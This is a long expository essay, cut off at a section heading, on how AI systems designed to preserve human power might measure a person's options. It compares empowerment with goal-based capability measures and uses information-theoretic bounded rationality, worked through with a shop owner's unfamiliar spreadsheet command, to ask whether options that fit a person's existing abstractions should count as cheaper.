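# Should options that fit a person's existing abstractions count as cheaper?

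## Options, abstractions and the measurement of what a person can do

Several AI safety researchers have proposed AI systems designed to preserve or expand what people can do. Such a system needs a measure of each person's options, and the measure has to work in ordinary cases. For example, a shop owner might keep her year's sales in a spreadsheet, with one row per sale, a column for the category of goods and another for the amount. She wants to know how much each category brought in. The program has a command that adds up the amounts for a category, and someone who knows it would need perhaps ten seconds, but she has no idea it exists. Does she have the option of totalling her sales by category?

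The program is on her computer, she can type, and the line that would total the toys is about twenty characters long. Yet she would probably go a year without typing it. She could instead sort the rows by category and add up each block on a calculator, but with three thousand rows that would take an afternoon, and she could easily make mistakes. She could also ask her nephew, if it occurred to her that there was anything to ask. So "yes" and "no" are both defensible answers to whether she can total the toys, and there is a decent case for saying that she can, but with more difficulty than an accountant would have.

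People can leave the question open, but a system that acts on a number has to settle it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) gives two reasons for having an AI track human power: AI systems might disempower people, suddenly or gradually, and the ability to pursue many different goals is essential to wellbeing. The paper also avoids having the system guess what each person wants, since preferences change and an observer cannot reliably recover them from behaviour. The system instead measures the range of things a person could bring about. How it scores the unknown command therefore affects whether it has any reason to teach the command, or even to keep it in the program.

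An *option* is an outcome that a person could bring about or a course of action they could take. What counts as an option depends heavily on what "could" means, as the owner's case shows. An *abstraction* is a concept or category that lets a person treat many situations or actions as one. For example, someone who has the abstraction "total by group" sees that sales by category, hours by employee and spending by month are the same problem. A *chunk* is a sequence of actions that a person stores and recalls as a single unit, as a practised bookkeeper does with the keystrokes of the command. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller argued that people stretch the tight limits on how much information they can take in and hold by grouping it into chunks and recoding it. Chunks also form through practice. In the experiments of the doctoral thesis *Learning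 Patterns and Abstractions from Perceptual Sequences* (2025), people responded to sequences with hidden regularities, and they learned longer chunks when the recurring units were longer. A person's *repertoire* is all the abstractions, chunks and skills they have at a given time.

Most of what follows uses the *bit* as its unit. One bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely alternatives. A choice among four equally likely alternatives takes two bits, among eight takes three, and among *k* takes log₂ *k*.

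### Empowerment

The older of the two measures in this field comes from robotics and the study of artificial life. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a single quantity that any organism would benefit from having more of. In their examples, a bacterium in sugar, a high-ranking chimpanzee and a person with money all have more options. They also drew on the board game Othello, where players found that having more available moves tends to go with a better position.

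Counting moves will not do as a general measure, because different actions can have the same result and the same action can have different results. Klyubin and his co-authors therefore treated the agent's actions as messages sent into the world. The agent performs some sequence of *n* actions, and at the end its sensors are in some state. Mutual information states how many bits the final sensor state carries, on average, about which sequence the agent performed, and it depends on how often the agent uses each sequence. Empowerment is the highest value that the mutual information can reach over all possible ways of distributing choices among the sequences:

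$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S),$$

where *A* is the action sequence and *S* the sensor state *n* steps later. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel. Later authors often put the state of the world in place of the sensor reading. If every action has one definite result, the formula comes down to counting: an agent that can reach eight distinguishable results has three bits of empowerment, and an agent whose actions make no difference to what it senses has none.

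Klyubin and colleagues included the sensor because they did not want to count control that an agent never perceives. For example, a neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire at will, but this would not count if the patient never perceived it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) recast an agent's options as its control over the environment together with its ability to sense that control.

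This condition excludes the neuron but not the spreadsheet command. If the owner typed the command, she would see the totals on her screen. The maximum is over every sequence of keystrokes, including the right one. With 64 keys and twenty characters there are 2¹²⁰ such sequences, and the definition doesn't account for how she would find the one she needs. The time horizon *n*, unlike her knowledge, affects how much the command adds to her empowerment. Over a whole afternoon, she could get the same totals with a calculator, so the command adds nothing. Over one minute, only the command can produce them, so it counts in full.

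Anthony (2017), in *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, a thesis that extends the empowerment framework, lists this as one of the framework's problems. Computing the value of a state requires what he calls a "God view", the distribution of outcomes for every possible sequence of moves from that state, and the original measure ignores the thinking this requires. He offers a partial defence, which is that the calculation can run on an imperfect model of the world, so one could use the agent's own. But if the shop owner's model of the program lacks a command, her score then leaves it out entirely. The command counts fully under the true model and not at all under hers, and neither score reflects that she could learn it in one short lesson.

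A second problem with empowerment is that it doesn't take a person's goals into account. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, construct a small world in which a person has four possible goals and three moves, and an assistant decides what will respond to those moves. In one setting, the moves control a board of seven switches, but every route to a goal is blocked. At each move the person can flip any one switch or leave the board alone, which makes 8³ = 512 distinguishable histories and 9 bits of empowerment. In the other setting, the switches are frozen and the person can reach any of the goals, but empowerment is only about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore picks the switchboard. The example is contrived, but a mismatch also appears in random environments.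 Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated a thousand one-step environments in which every outcome was a possible goal and the simulated person always took the best action. Within each environment they ranked fifty states by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with goal attainment. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order.

None of this makes empowerment a mistake, because it scores a situation by how much influence an agent would have there if it could find and execute anything. The distribution of actions that maximises this influence is, as Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors write, "not a model of what the human will do".

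### Counting goals a person can attain

The newer measure starts from goals, and it puts a model of the person inside the formula. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, treat a goal as a set of states of the world that somebody might want to bring about. For each goal *g* on a long list of possible ones, they ask how likely the person would be to attain it if the person were pursuing it. The behaviour they assume is that of a modelled human, who may be forgetful, habit-bound or misinformed, and the answer is the capability *C*. It equals 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it is the expected capability one step later, multiplied by a discount factor γ slightly below 1, and it is 0 if the story ends without the goal. *C* is thus a probability of success, marked down for delay. Individual power combines the capabilities:

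$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1.$$

Suppose the person can attain any one of *k* goals for certain and there is no delay to speak of. Each term in the sum is then 1 raised to the power ζ, which is 1; the sum is *k*, and *I* = log₂ *k* bits, whatever the value of ζ. Two assured goals give one bit, and each doubling of the number adds another. (With delay the figure drops a little. If γ is 0.99 and ζ is 2, one step of waiting costs about 0.03 bits.)

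Heitzig and Potham derive the formula's shape from conditions they want any such measure to meet. The labels of the goals should not matter, a goal the person cannot reach should add nothing, and a goal on which two situations agree should not affect which ranks higher. Together with continuity, these conditions force a sum with one term per goal. If reducing all capabilities by the same factor must never reverse a ranking, each term has to be *C* raised to some exponent. The logarithm comes from requiring a person's power to add up across independent affairs, so that two bits of choice at work and one bit at home make three.

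The exponent ζ determines how much reliability counts. Compare a person who can pick between two certain outcomes with a person who can pick between two coin tosses, each of which leads to one of two further outcomes. The second person has four possible goals, each attainable with probability one half. At ζ = 1 the sums are equal, 2 and 4 × ½. At ζ = 2 the second person's sum falls to 4 × ¼ = 1, which gives zero bits, while the first person still has one bit. Heitzig and Potham think the first person has more power, which requires ζ > 1. They suggest ζ = 2, largely on grounds of symmetry. If chance alone picks among *k* outcomes, the formula then gives −log₂ *k*, as far below zero as full control is above it. Symmetry is a neat but not compelling reason, and the choice matters because a larger exponent gives less credit for anything a person does unreliably.

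The shop owner's power depends on how likely she is, under the model, to get the results she might want. Suppose there are four such results from her spreadsheet. She can always get three of them, and the fourth is the totals by category. With delay ignored and ζ = 2, her power is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, if she would never get the totals under the model. If she would get them half the time, perhaps by asking around, her power is about 1.70 bits. If she is certain to get them, it is 2 bits, which is also her empowerment over these four results regardless of what she knows. Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is never lower than empowerment for a flawless chooser in a one-off choice with ζ = 1. That guarantee doesn't apply when the modelled person can fall short, as the owner does.

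The result also depends a good deal on how the goals are listed. Suppose the shop sells twelve categories of goods and the list has a separate goal for the total of each. The command then accounts for twelve terms in the sum instead of one, and learning it raises her score from 1.58 bits to 3.91. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem and suggest that one way around it is to derive the goals mechanically from the states in the system's model of the world. That removes the hand-written list, but the count then depends on how the model divides up the world.

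### Two questions about the owner's missing command

Neither measure accounts for whether an option fits the concepts a person already has. The capability *C* comes closest, because the model of the person may include her ignorance. But *C* is one half both when she finds the command only half the time and when she knows the command but the program crashes half the time. She lacks a concept in the first case and needs better software in the second. Information-theoretic models of decision-making offer a way to distinguish these cases, since they assign each choice a number of bits according to how far it lies from what the person would do by default. Should options that fit a person's repertoire then be assigned fewer bits than options that do not?

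The other question is how much an option outside the repertoire is worth to the owner before she has learned it. She could learn the "total by group" command in ten minutes, and would then find it as easy as sorting a column. A measure based on her present concepts would rate the command as difficult or exclude it. If the measure looks past those concepts, it returns to the view from above, in which she can already use every function of the program. It also matters that learning the command would open many options at once, most of which she has never thought of wanting.

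Both questions are easy to confuse with a third, what the owner will manage to do, which is a matter of prediction. A researcher can watch a few hundred shop owners with spreadsheets, record how many find the command, fit a model and test it on the next hundred. What the owner is free to do depends on what ought to count. If the tax office lets any trader contest an assessment within thirty days, but she has never heard of the rule, a good forecast would put the chance that she contests hers near zero. If the legislature then abolished the rule, the forecast would hardly change, but many people would still say that she had lost something. Others would reply that a right nobody told her about was never worth much to her, and that counting it makes the tax office look better than it should. More data on her behaviour would not settle which side is right.

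Heitzig and Potham's measure involves both prediction and value judgments. It doesn't require predicting what the owner will want, because it sums over all the goals on the list and counts one she will never pursue like any other. It does require predicting how she would fare if she tried. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out for their own results, which rest on the same capabilities, conclusions about the modelled person hold for the real one only as far as the model is accurate. The value judgments lie in the exponent, the list of goals, the equal weight given to each goal, and the choice of whether to model the owner as she is now or as she would be after an evening with the manual. Better experiments on how people choose would make either model more accurate, but choosing between them requires an argument about what she is owed.

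## How a choice gets an information cost, and how a known concept lowers it

A person who has not thought about a case still has tendencies. When the shop owner opens her spreadsheet, she will most likely scroll to the bottom and type in the day's sales, but she sometimes sorts the rows and occasionally prints something. Let *p*₀(*a*) be the probability that she takes action *a* before considering the case. These probabilities are her *default distribution*, which much of the literature calls the prior. Thinking moves her away from this default, and a family of models from information theory defines the *selection cost* of a choice as the number of bits needed to move from the default to that choice. Selection cost distinguishes two cases that the capability *C* treated as one. A command she has no concept for has a high selection cost because its default probability is tiny. If she knows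 the command but the program keeps crashing, the selection cost is low and only her chance of success suffers.

### Why the cost is a logarithm

*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) derives the formula for the cost from three axioms. They concern a change from one state of information to a narrower one, such as from "she will use some menu command" to "she will use the sort command". First, the cost of the change is a number that depends only on the probability of the narrower state given the wider one. Second, costs add up, so narrowing in two stages costs the same as narrowing in one. Third, less probable states cost more to reach.

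Suppose a menu has eight equally likely commands. The owner can first settle which half of the menu she wants, with probability 1/2, and then which of the four remaining commands, with probability 1/4. Or she can go straight to the command, with probability 1/8. The probabilities multiply and the costs have to add, so the cost function must turn products into sums. Only the logarithm does this for every probability:

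$$\text{cost} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log p .$$

The command takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, one for the half and two for the rest. The constant 1/β sets how much work each bit takes. Ortega and Braun illustrate this with a gas molecule in a box. Pushing the molecule into a fraction *p* of the volume fixes −log *p* bits about its position and takes work proportional to that number. Setting a coin to heads and turning a train to face north can fix the same number of bits, but turning the train takes much more work.

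The first assumption, that cost depends only on probability, matters most. It means that an action's length, or how tiring it is, can affect its cost only by changing its probability under the default. The theorem shows that costs meeting these assumptions are logarithmic, but whether human effort meets them is an empirical question.

### Utility minus the price of bits

Let *w* be the situation a person is in and *U*(*w*, *a*) the utility of taking action *a* there. Someone with unlimited resources would take the action with the highest utility. A limited person does better to weigh the gain in utility against the bits that it takes. In the notation of Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, such a person's behaviour *p*(*a*|*w*) maximises

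$$\sum_a p(a|w)\,U(w,a)\;-\;\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a p(a|w)\,\log\frac{p(a|w)}{p_0(a)} .$$

Physicists know expressions of this form as free energies. The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the final behaviour from the default. For each action, it takes the factor by which thinking raised or lowered the action's probability, and it averages the logarithm of that factor over what the person ends up doing. If she sticks to her default, every factor is 1 and the divergence is zero. If she ends up certain to take action *a*, a single term remains, and the selection cost is

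$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p_0(a)} .$$

It is fairly easy to see which behaviour maximises the objective. At the best point, moving a sliver of probability from one action to another must bring no gain. That requires *U* − (1/β) log(*p*/*p*₀) to have the same value for every action she might take, which gives

$$p(a|w)=\frac{p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(w,a)}}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\sum_{a'}p_0(a')\,e^{\beta U(w,a')} .$$

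So the person starts from her default, multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with utility, and rescales so that the total is 1. (The *e* belongs with natural logarithms. With costs in bits, as in the examples below, a 2 takes its place.)

β is the *resource parameter*, and it determines how strongly value can pull a choice away from the default. As β goes to zero, bits become infinitely expensive and the person simply follows *p*₀. As β goes to infinity, bits become free, and she always takes the best action, provided that its default probability is not exactly zero. If the default is uniform, *p*₀ cancels out and what remains is the Boltzmann rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to *e*^{βU}. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes that rule as one of the simplest departures from assuming that people are fully rational,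 with a long record of use in modelling their choices. From the present point of view, the Boltzmann rule describes a person with no habits.

Suppose the owner's nephew once showed her the command for totals, and she half remembers it. By default she would use it one time in 16, and the calculator otherwise. Let a quick total be worth 1 and an afternoon with the calculator 0, and set β at 4 bits per unit of utility, so that each bit of information reduces her net utility by 0.25. Making certain of using the command would take log₂ 16 = 4 bits, which cancels the entire gain. If she did no thinking, she would get 1/16 on average. She does best by using the command about 52 per cent of the time, which takes about 1.1 bits and leaves a net utility of about 0.24. With β at 8, she would use it about 94 per cent of the time.

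On the account in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015), the owner doesn't have to calculate the best balance between utility and bits, which may be harder than the original choice. She tries only to maximise utility, until she runs out of resources at a moment she could not foresee. An observer can then describe the result as if she had maximised utility minus a cost. Ortega, Braun and colleagues object to models in which an agent reasons about the costs of its own reasoning, because that extra reasoning has costs too, and the regress never ends.

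### Choosing by drawing from the default

The same theory can be read more concretely as a person letting possible actions come to mind at random until one is good enough. In Ortega and colleagues' version of this search, the agent repeatedly draws actions from its default probabilities until it hits the target. If the target has default probability *p*, this takes 1/*p* draws on average, and the selection cost is the logarithm of that average. An action with a default probability of 1/16 takes 16 draws on average, which is a cost of 4 bits. Each additional bit doubles the expected length of the search.

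A person who is willing to accept a worse option can stop searching sooner. In rejection sampling, the agent accepts the best action whenever it comes up and accepts a worse one with a probability that shrinks as β or the shortfall in utility grows. With β at 4, the owner accepts the command every time she thinks of it and the calculator one time in 16. She stops after about eight draws on average and ends up with the command 52 per cent of the time. Rejection sampling produces exactly the proportions given by the formula, so a person can behave as the objective requires without computing *Z* or comparing all the alternatives.

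The number of alternatives does not by itself make a choice harder. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million policies with a uniform default. The number of policies the agent had to inspect depended on β and on the proportion of good policies, so a larger set with the same proportion would have been no harder. Splitting an action into finer ones also leaves the effort of the decision unchanged, provided the action's default probability is divided among them. By contrast, splitting one goal into twelve can more than double a person's score on Heitzig and Potham's power measure.

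This reading makes bits more concrete, but it shouldn't be taken as a description of what happens in anyone's head. Genewein and colleagues note that the information measure gives a lower bound for any mechanism that produces the same change in behaviour. Mechanisms may differ widely in efficiency, and the price per bit has to reflect that difference. They concede that this price can be hard to determine in practice.

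### The default that is cheapest on average

So far the default has come from nowhere. If a person faces many situations, some defaults will serve her better than others, and one can ask which default makes her average cost lowest. Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, take the average over situations and maximise over *p*₀ as well as over behaviour. The best default is the marginal distribution of the person's own actions,

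$$p_0(a)=\sum_w p(w)\,p(a|w)=p(a),$$

that is, the frequency with which she takes each action over all the situations she meets.

To see why, take her behaviour as fixed and let her default be any distribution *q*. The average divergence then splits into two parts:

$$\sum_w p(w)\,D_{KL}\big(p(a|w)\,\|\,q(a)\big)=I(W;A)+D_{KL}\big(p(a)\,\|\,q(a)\big).$$

The last term is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *p*(*a*). That leaves *I*(*W*;*A*), the mutual information between situations and actions, which measures how much information her action carries about the situation that prompted it. Empowerment applies the same quantity to actions and sensor readings.

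Suppose that half of the owner's spreadsheet jobs call for sorting, a quarter for printing and a quarter for a chart. With a default that is uniform over the three, every job has an information cost of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. With a default that matches the frequencies, sorting takes 1 bit and the other two take 2 bits each, for an average of 1.5 bits. Ortega and Braun point out the parallel with a good code, which gives frequent messages short codewords and rare messages long ones.

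The best behaviour and the best default depend on each other. For a single decision, alternating between the two formulas is guaranteed to reach the optimum. Grau-Moya and Braun (2015), in *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors*, found a way for an agent to reach it from experience. The agent chooses by rejection sampling, then shifts its default slightly towards the action it accepted. In simulations with ten actions and five environments, the default converged to the optimal one and the number of draws per decision fell, so practice in effect made frequent actions easier to choose. Agents with a higher β took longer to converge and needed more draws.

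With an information cost, an agent can also do better by treating different situations as if they were the same. Genewein and Braun give an example with two equally likely tasks. One action is worth 1 in the first task and 0 in the second, another is worth the reverse, and a third is worth 0.7 in both. Always picking the right action takes one bit per task. At β = 100, the agent uses that bit. At β = 1, it takes the 0.7 action every time, and the mutual information is zero. Genewein and colleagues found several levels of this grouping in a simulated shop that recommends a second purchase. The ideal companion to a laptop is a laptop sleeve, with a utility of 3. The best-selling item in the laptop's category has a utility of 2.2, and the best-seller in all of electronics has a utility of 1.6. With β at 1.3, the system mostly recommended the category's best-seller. The grouping came from the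 utilities and the information cost, without any instruction to group products.

An abstraction of this kind takes less information to choose because it is less specific. *Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2019) illustrates this with a guessing game that uses photographs of twelve animals, before testing the theory on human subjects. Naming the exact animal takes about 3.6 bits and pays $1. Naming one of six categories, such as "dog", takes about 2.6 bits and pays $0.80, and naming one of three larger groups, such as "mammal", takes about 1.6 bits and pays $0.60. A player limited to 2.6 bits can name the category and earn $0.80, or guess between the two animals in it and earn $0.50 on average.

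The owner's "total by group" differs slightly from this because she loses no precision by using it, and the total for toys is exact. The theory needs a second level to represent a concept that gives a precise action a low information cost.

### A concept first, then an action

Genewein and colleagues introduce the second level with a medical practice. A general practitioner who refers a patient to a heart specialist has not yet chosen a treatment, but the specialist now has far fewer treatments to consider. In their formal version, the person first picks a model *x* in light of the situation *w*. A model is a stored distribution over actions, *p*(*a*|*x*), and it serves as the default for the next step, in which the person picks the action itself. The objective is

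$$\mathbb{E}[U]-\frac{1}{\beta_1}I(W;X)-\frac{1}{\beta_3}I(W;A|X).$$

*I*(*W*;*X*) is the average number of bits spent on picking the right model, and *I*(*W*;*A*|*X*) is the average number spent on fitting the action to the case once the model is in place. Each has its own price. *An Information-theoretic On-line Learning Principle for Specialization in Hierarchical Decision-Making Systems* (2019) uses the same objective for a selector that passes cases on to experts, and writes out the solution:

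$$p(x|w)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta_1\Delta F(w,x)},\qquad p(a|w,x)\propto p(a|x)\,e^{\beta_3U(w,a)}.$$

Both lines have the form of the single-step solution. In the first, Δ*F*(*w*, *x*) replaces utility. It is the expected utility of acting under model *x*, minus a penalty for the bits of information the person still has to use to choose an action. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes such a quantity as a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed payoff a person would accept in place of the later decision. The models follow the rule for the best default, so the optimal *p*(*a*|*x*) is the frequency of each action across the situations in which the person picks *x*.

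Which models are worth having depends on how common each case is. The medical simulation has one heart disease and two lung diseases, each in two types, and the first stage can make only three referrals. When all the types were equally common, the best first stage separated heart disease, lung disease A and lung disease B, and the heart specialist used the remaining budget to tell the two heart types apart. When heart disease was more common, the best first stage separated the two heart types itself and put all lung patients together. Genewein and colleagues have no proof that their procedure finds the optimum for two-level systems, and they report that its result sometimes depended on where it started.

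A second level doesn't automatically save bits. In another simulation of the same practice, a single-level system needed about 2.6 bits per patient to choose the best treatment every time. At 10 bits per unit of utility, that costs 0.26 units. Genewein and colleagues then supposed there were cheaper processors, at about 15 bits per unit, that could each handle at most 1.58 bits, enough to choose among three options. Two levels of these processors handled the same 2.6 bits for about 0.17 units, and the whole saving came from the lower cost per bit. They found that using both levels helps only if picking a model costs less per bit than fitting the action and there are too few models to do the whole job. Otherwise all the processing shifts to one level.

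### Nineteen bits against five

For the shop owner, a stored procedure does lower the number of bits. Suppose she can also get her totals by category through the menus in six steps, with eight commands equally likely by default at each step. *Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints* (Larsson, Braun and Tsiotras, 2017) extends the theory to sequences of decisions by adding up each step's information cost. It also discounts later steps, but this hardly matters over six menu choices. Each step takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the six steps take 18. Choosing the mode, such as whether the totals appear as amounts or percentages, takes one more bit, for a total of 19.

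Now suppose she has learned "total by group" and stored the six steps as a chunk. It is one of 16 procedures she knows by name, all equally likely by default. Picking it takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits and the mode takes one more, so the information cost is 5 bits. The chunk saves 14 bits each time she wants the totals, even though she may physically perform the same six steps.

Finding a 5-bit option by random draws takes 32 tries on average, and finding a 19-bit option takes more than half a million. The second figure holds only for someone who tries complete sequences at random and learns only at the end of each whether it was right. If the program showed her after each step whether she was on the right track, she would need about eight tries per step, or 48 for all six. The selection cost would be 18 bits in both cases. So bits add up over a sequence, but they are a poor guide to how long a search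 takes when the program gives feedback along the way.

Her new procedure also slightly increases the number of bits needed to specify each of the others. When she knew only 15, each took log₂ 15, or about 3.91 bits. With the sixteenth, each takes 4. The extra 0.09 bits is small compared with the 14 she saves by using the new procedure, but it applies every time she uses one of the other fifteen. She would have to use them about 150 times for each use of the new one before the increase cancelled the saving. A person with the best default would avoid a net loss, because she would not treat all 16 as equally likely. If she needed totals by group only once in a thousand jobs, the best default would give the procedure a probability of 1/1000. It would then take about 10 bits to specify, and each of the others would take little more than a thousandth of a bit extra.

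The 14-bit saving comes from a change in her default. Before the lesson, her default ranged over single menu commands and gave the right sequence a probability of 1 in 2¹⁸. After the lesson, it ranges over whole procedures and gives the sequence a probability of 1 in 16. If she had a single-level default over complete sequences, with the mode included and the same frequencies, the choice would have a probability of 1 in 32 and would again take 5 bits. The saving depends just as much on the starting description. If she typed the twenty-character line instead, with 64 equally likely keys, the choice would take 120 bits before the lesson, and the same chunk would appear to save far more.

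### What the five bits leave out

Picking a procedure is one thing, and calling up its contents is another. In the two-level objective, the step from her overall distribution of actions *p*(*a*) to the stored distribution *p*(*a*|*x*) is free. Its size is the mutual information *I*(*X*;*A*), which measures how much knowing the model narrows down the action, and the objective has no term for it. Genewein and colleagues are open about this. They point out that because the term carries no cost, it is generally desirable to make it large, and they go on to a general case with a third price:

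$$\mathbb{E}[U]-\frac{1}{\beta_1}I(W;X)-\frac{1}{\beta_2}I(X;A)-\frac{1}{\beta_3}I(W;A|X).$$

The two-level objective is the special case in which β₂ is infinite. A finite β₂ represents the effort of switching models, for example by loading a set of parameters or "reading the model from memory". This effort is expected to be small.

This assumption makes a noticeable difference to the owner's total. Suppose she uses all 16 procedures equally often, each in two equally common modes. She then has 32 complete sequences, and knowing the procedure narrows them to two, so *I*(*X*;*A*) is 4 bits. If loading costs as much per bit as choosing, the total is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 bits, and the chunk saves 10 bits instead of 14. One could also measure loading from her old default over single menu commands. Recall would then take 18 bits and bring the total to 23, more than before she knew the procedure. Genewein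 and colleagues don't define the term that way, and it would be an odd account of a well-practised chunk, whose whole advantage is that she no longer has to assemble it. Still, the claim that a known concept lowers the information cost depends partly on what cost one assigns to recall, which the theory leaves open.

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2018), in *When Waiting Is Not an Option*, study artificial agents that learn stored courses of action. They assume that switching to a new one has a fixed cost η and that carrying it out has none. Six separate menu choices would cost the owner 6η and one stored procedure η, so longer chunks spread the cost over more steps. Chunks also make a sequence cheaper under the bit count, but that count depends on the size of the repertoire, whereas η is the same whether she knows 15 procedures or 1,500, and whether a procedure is rare or common.

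None of the objectives in these models includes a term for learning. Their information terms all apply to decisions that a person makes with the models she already has. In Grau-Moya and Braun's simulations, the default does change with experience, and a learning rate sets how fast it moves, but the objective subtracts nothing for the change. *Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* touches on learning time by treating not yet having learned about a particular animal as another limit on resources, since learning about it might take longer than the time available for an answer. The owner's totals were 19 bits before her ten-minute lesson and 5 bits after it. Neither figure includes the ten minutes, so she cannot work out from the equations alone how many uses would make up for them.

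## Frequent, expressible and doable: what a low cost can mean

An option's selection cost depends only on its default probability, which several facts about a person can raise or lower. *Frequency* is how often the person has chosen the option before. *Expressibility* is how briefly the person can describe it in concepts they already have. *Executability* is whether the person can carry it out. *Consideration* is whether it comes to mind when the person is choosing, and the options that do come to mind form the *consideration set*.

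These properties go together in most of what the shop owner does. She locks up every evening, has a name for it, can do it in the dark and never forgets. In the cases below, an action has some of the properties but not others.

| Option | Chosen before? | Brief in her concepts? | Can she do it? | Does it come to mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch in a park she has never visited | Never | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
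| The finger movements for a familiar word | Daily | Hardly | Yes | She doesn't need to think of them |
| A backflip | Never | Yes | No | Rarely |
| A legal remedy that only her lawyer knows | Never | No | With the lawyer's help | Only if she asks |

### Lunch in the park

Suppose the owner ate lunch on 250 working days last year, 200 times at the counter and 50 times in the café across the road. She has never been into the park behind the church, though she passes its gate every morning. If her default matches these frequencies, the counter takes about 0.3 bits and the café about 2.3. The park has a frequency of zero, so it takes infinitely many bits, even though she knows what a park is and can carry a sandwich there.

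A modeller would normally fix the zero by adding one imaginary visit to every place on a list. With 32 places, the park then takes about 8.1 bits. But somebody has to write the list, and the obvious way is to use the places she can name. Even without this fix, counting needs a vocabulary, because the count depends on how her choice is described. She has chosen "lunch" 250 times out of 250, but "lunch at the counter with the radio on and rain outside" perhaps twice.

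Concepts cover cases that a person has never met. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Abstraction*, describe a hiker who has to get back to a camp across a river. The idea of crossing the river covers many courses of action, so the hiker can use it on an unfamiliar stretch of bank. There is some evidence that people plan this way. *Cognitive maps are generative programs* (2025) tested people on maps with repeated pieces and found that they reused a plan from one piece to the next, even though this made the whole route worse. The owner could presumably reuse what she knows about eating outdoors in the same way.

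### Movements a person cannot describe

Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013) reports an experiment with 100 people who typed 72 words a minute on average, with 94 per cent accuracy. When the researchers gave them a blank keyboard and 80 seconds to fill in the letters, they placed an average of only 15 correctly. Another 24 skilled typists could place only 17 letters soon after learning a keyboard with a different layout, so the first group had probably not simply forgotten positions they once knew.

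So a person can make a movement often and easily while having almost no words for it. The typists could say which *word* they were typing. A chunk belongs to a person's repertoire even if the person can't report what is in it, and "type *toys*" is a brief description for anyone who has that chunk. Expressibility therefore has to mean brevity in terms of the whole repertoire, including skills. If it meant brevity in words, much of what people do best would count as foreign to them.

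### A backflip

The owner can name a backflip and would recognise one, but she would almost certainly fail if she tried it. A measure that used only selection cost would therefore be misleading. Heitzig and Potham's capability *C* already handles this case. Her chance of completing a backflip is about zero, so the goal adds almost nothing to her power, however few bits it takes to pick. Whether she can do it should be counted in the chance of success, and including it in the default as well would count it twice.

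Machine-written plans show the same gap. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022), the language model GPT-3 wrote plans for 88 tasks. Its plans were about as long as human ones, at nearly ten steps, but only about 8 per cent were executable, compared with 100 per cent of the human plans.

A short description can also cover a lot of work. "Repaint the shop" is three words long, but the job takes a week. *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction* (2018) gives the example of a puzzle-game program with 13 instructions that generates 38 actions.

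### A remedy that only the lawyer knows

Suppose the owner's landlord is keeping the deposit on a storeroom, and a statute lets tenants claim twice the sum if the landlord misses a deadline. She has no concept of such a claim, but she can pick it out with a brief description, "whatever my lawyer suggests about the deposit". That description is brief only because the lawyer supplies the content. If descriptions like this counted in full, everything her advisers know would count as being as easy for her to choose as a phone call. It seems better to count two choices, asking the lawyer and deciding on the claim after the lawyer explains it.

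People may never ask a lawyer, because they often don't see that there is anything to ask about. In *Accessing Justice in the Contemporary USA*, Sandefur (2014) surveyed 668 adults in an American city about problems involving civil law, such as debts, evictions and lost wages. They described only 9 per cent of these situations as legal. They used a lawyer, or considered it, in 39 per cent of the situations they thought were legal and 14 per cent of the others. This doesn't show that thinking of a problem as legal made people more likely to consider a lawyer, since they may reserve the word "legal" for problems that usually involve lawyers, such as divorce.

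Many more people apply the label when someone prompts them. *Unequal and Unjust* (2026), a report from Equal Justice Works, an American organisation that works to widen access to legal help, reports a survey in which 1,613 people were asked to pick out the legal issues from a list. Half picked a dispute with a landlord, and 48 per cent picked a foreclosure. The two surveys differ too much to compare directly, but some people plausibly have the concept and don't think of it during a quarrel.

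Some psychologists count an action as an option only if the person thinks of it. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* treats options as mental representations of possible actions, because a person could do an almost infinite number of things at any moment and never considers most of them. *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices* gives the example of a waitress who offers a drink without showing a menu, so the customer can choose only a drink that he or she recalls. This definition is too narrow for measuring what a person can do, because the owner can have lunch in the park even on days when she doesn't think of it.

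The park, the backflip and the legal claim could each have a tiny default probability, but the owner would need different help with each. A reminder is enough for the park, while the legal claim takes an explanation and the backflip takes months in a gym.

### Measuring descriptions instead of counting choices

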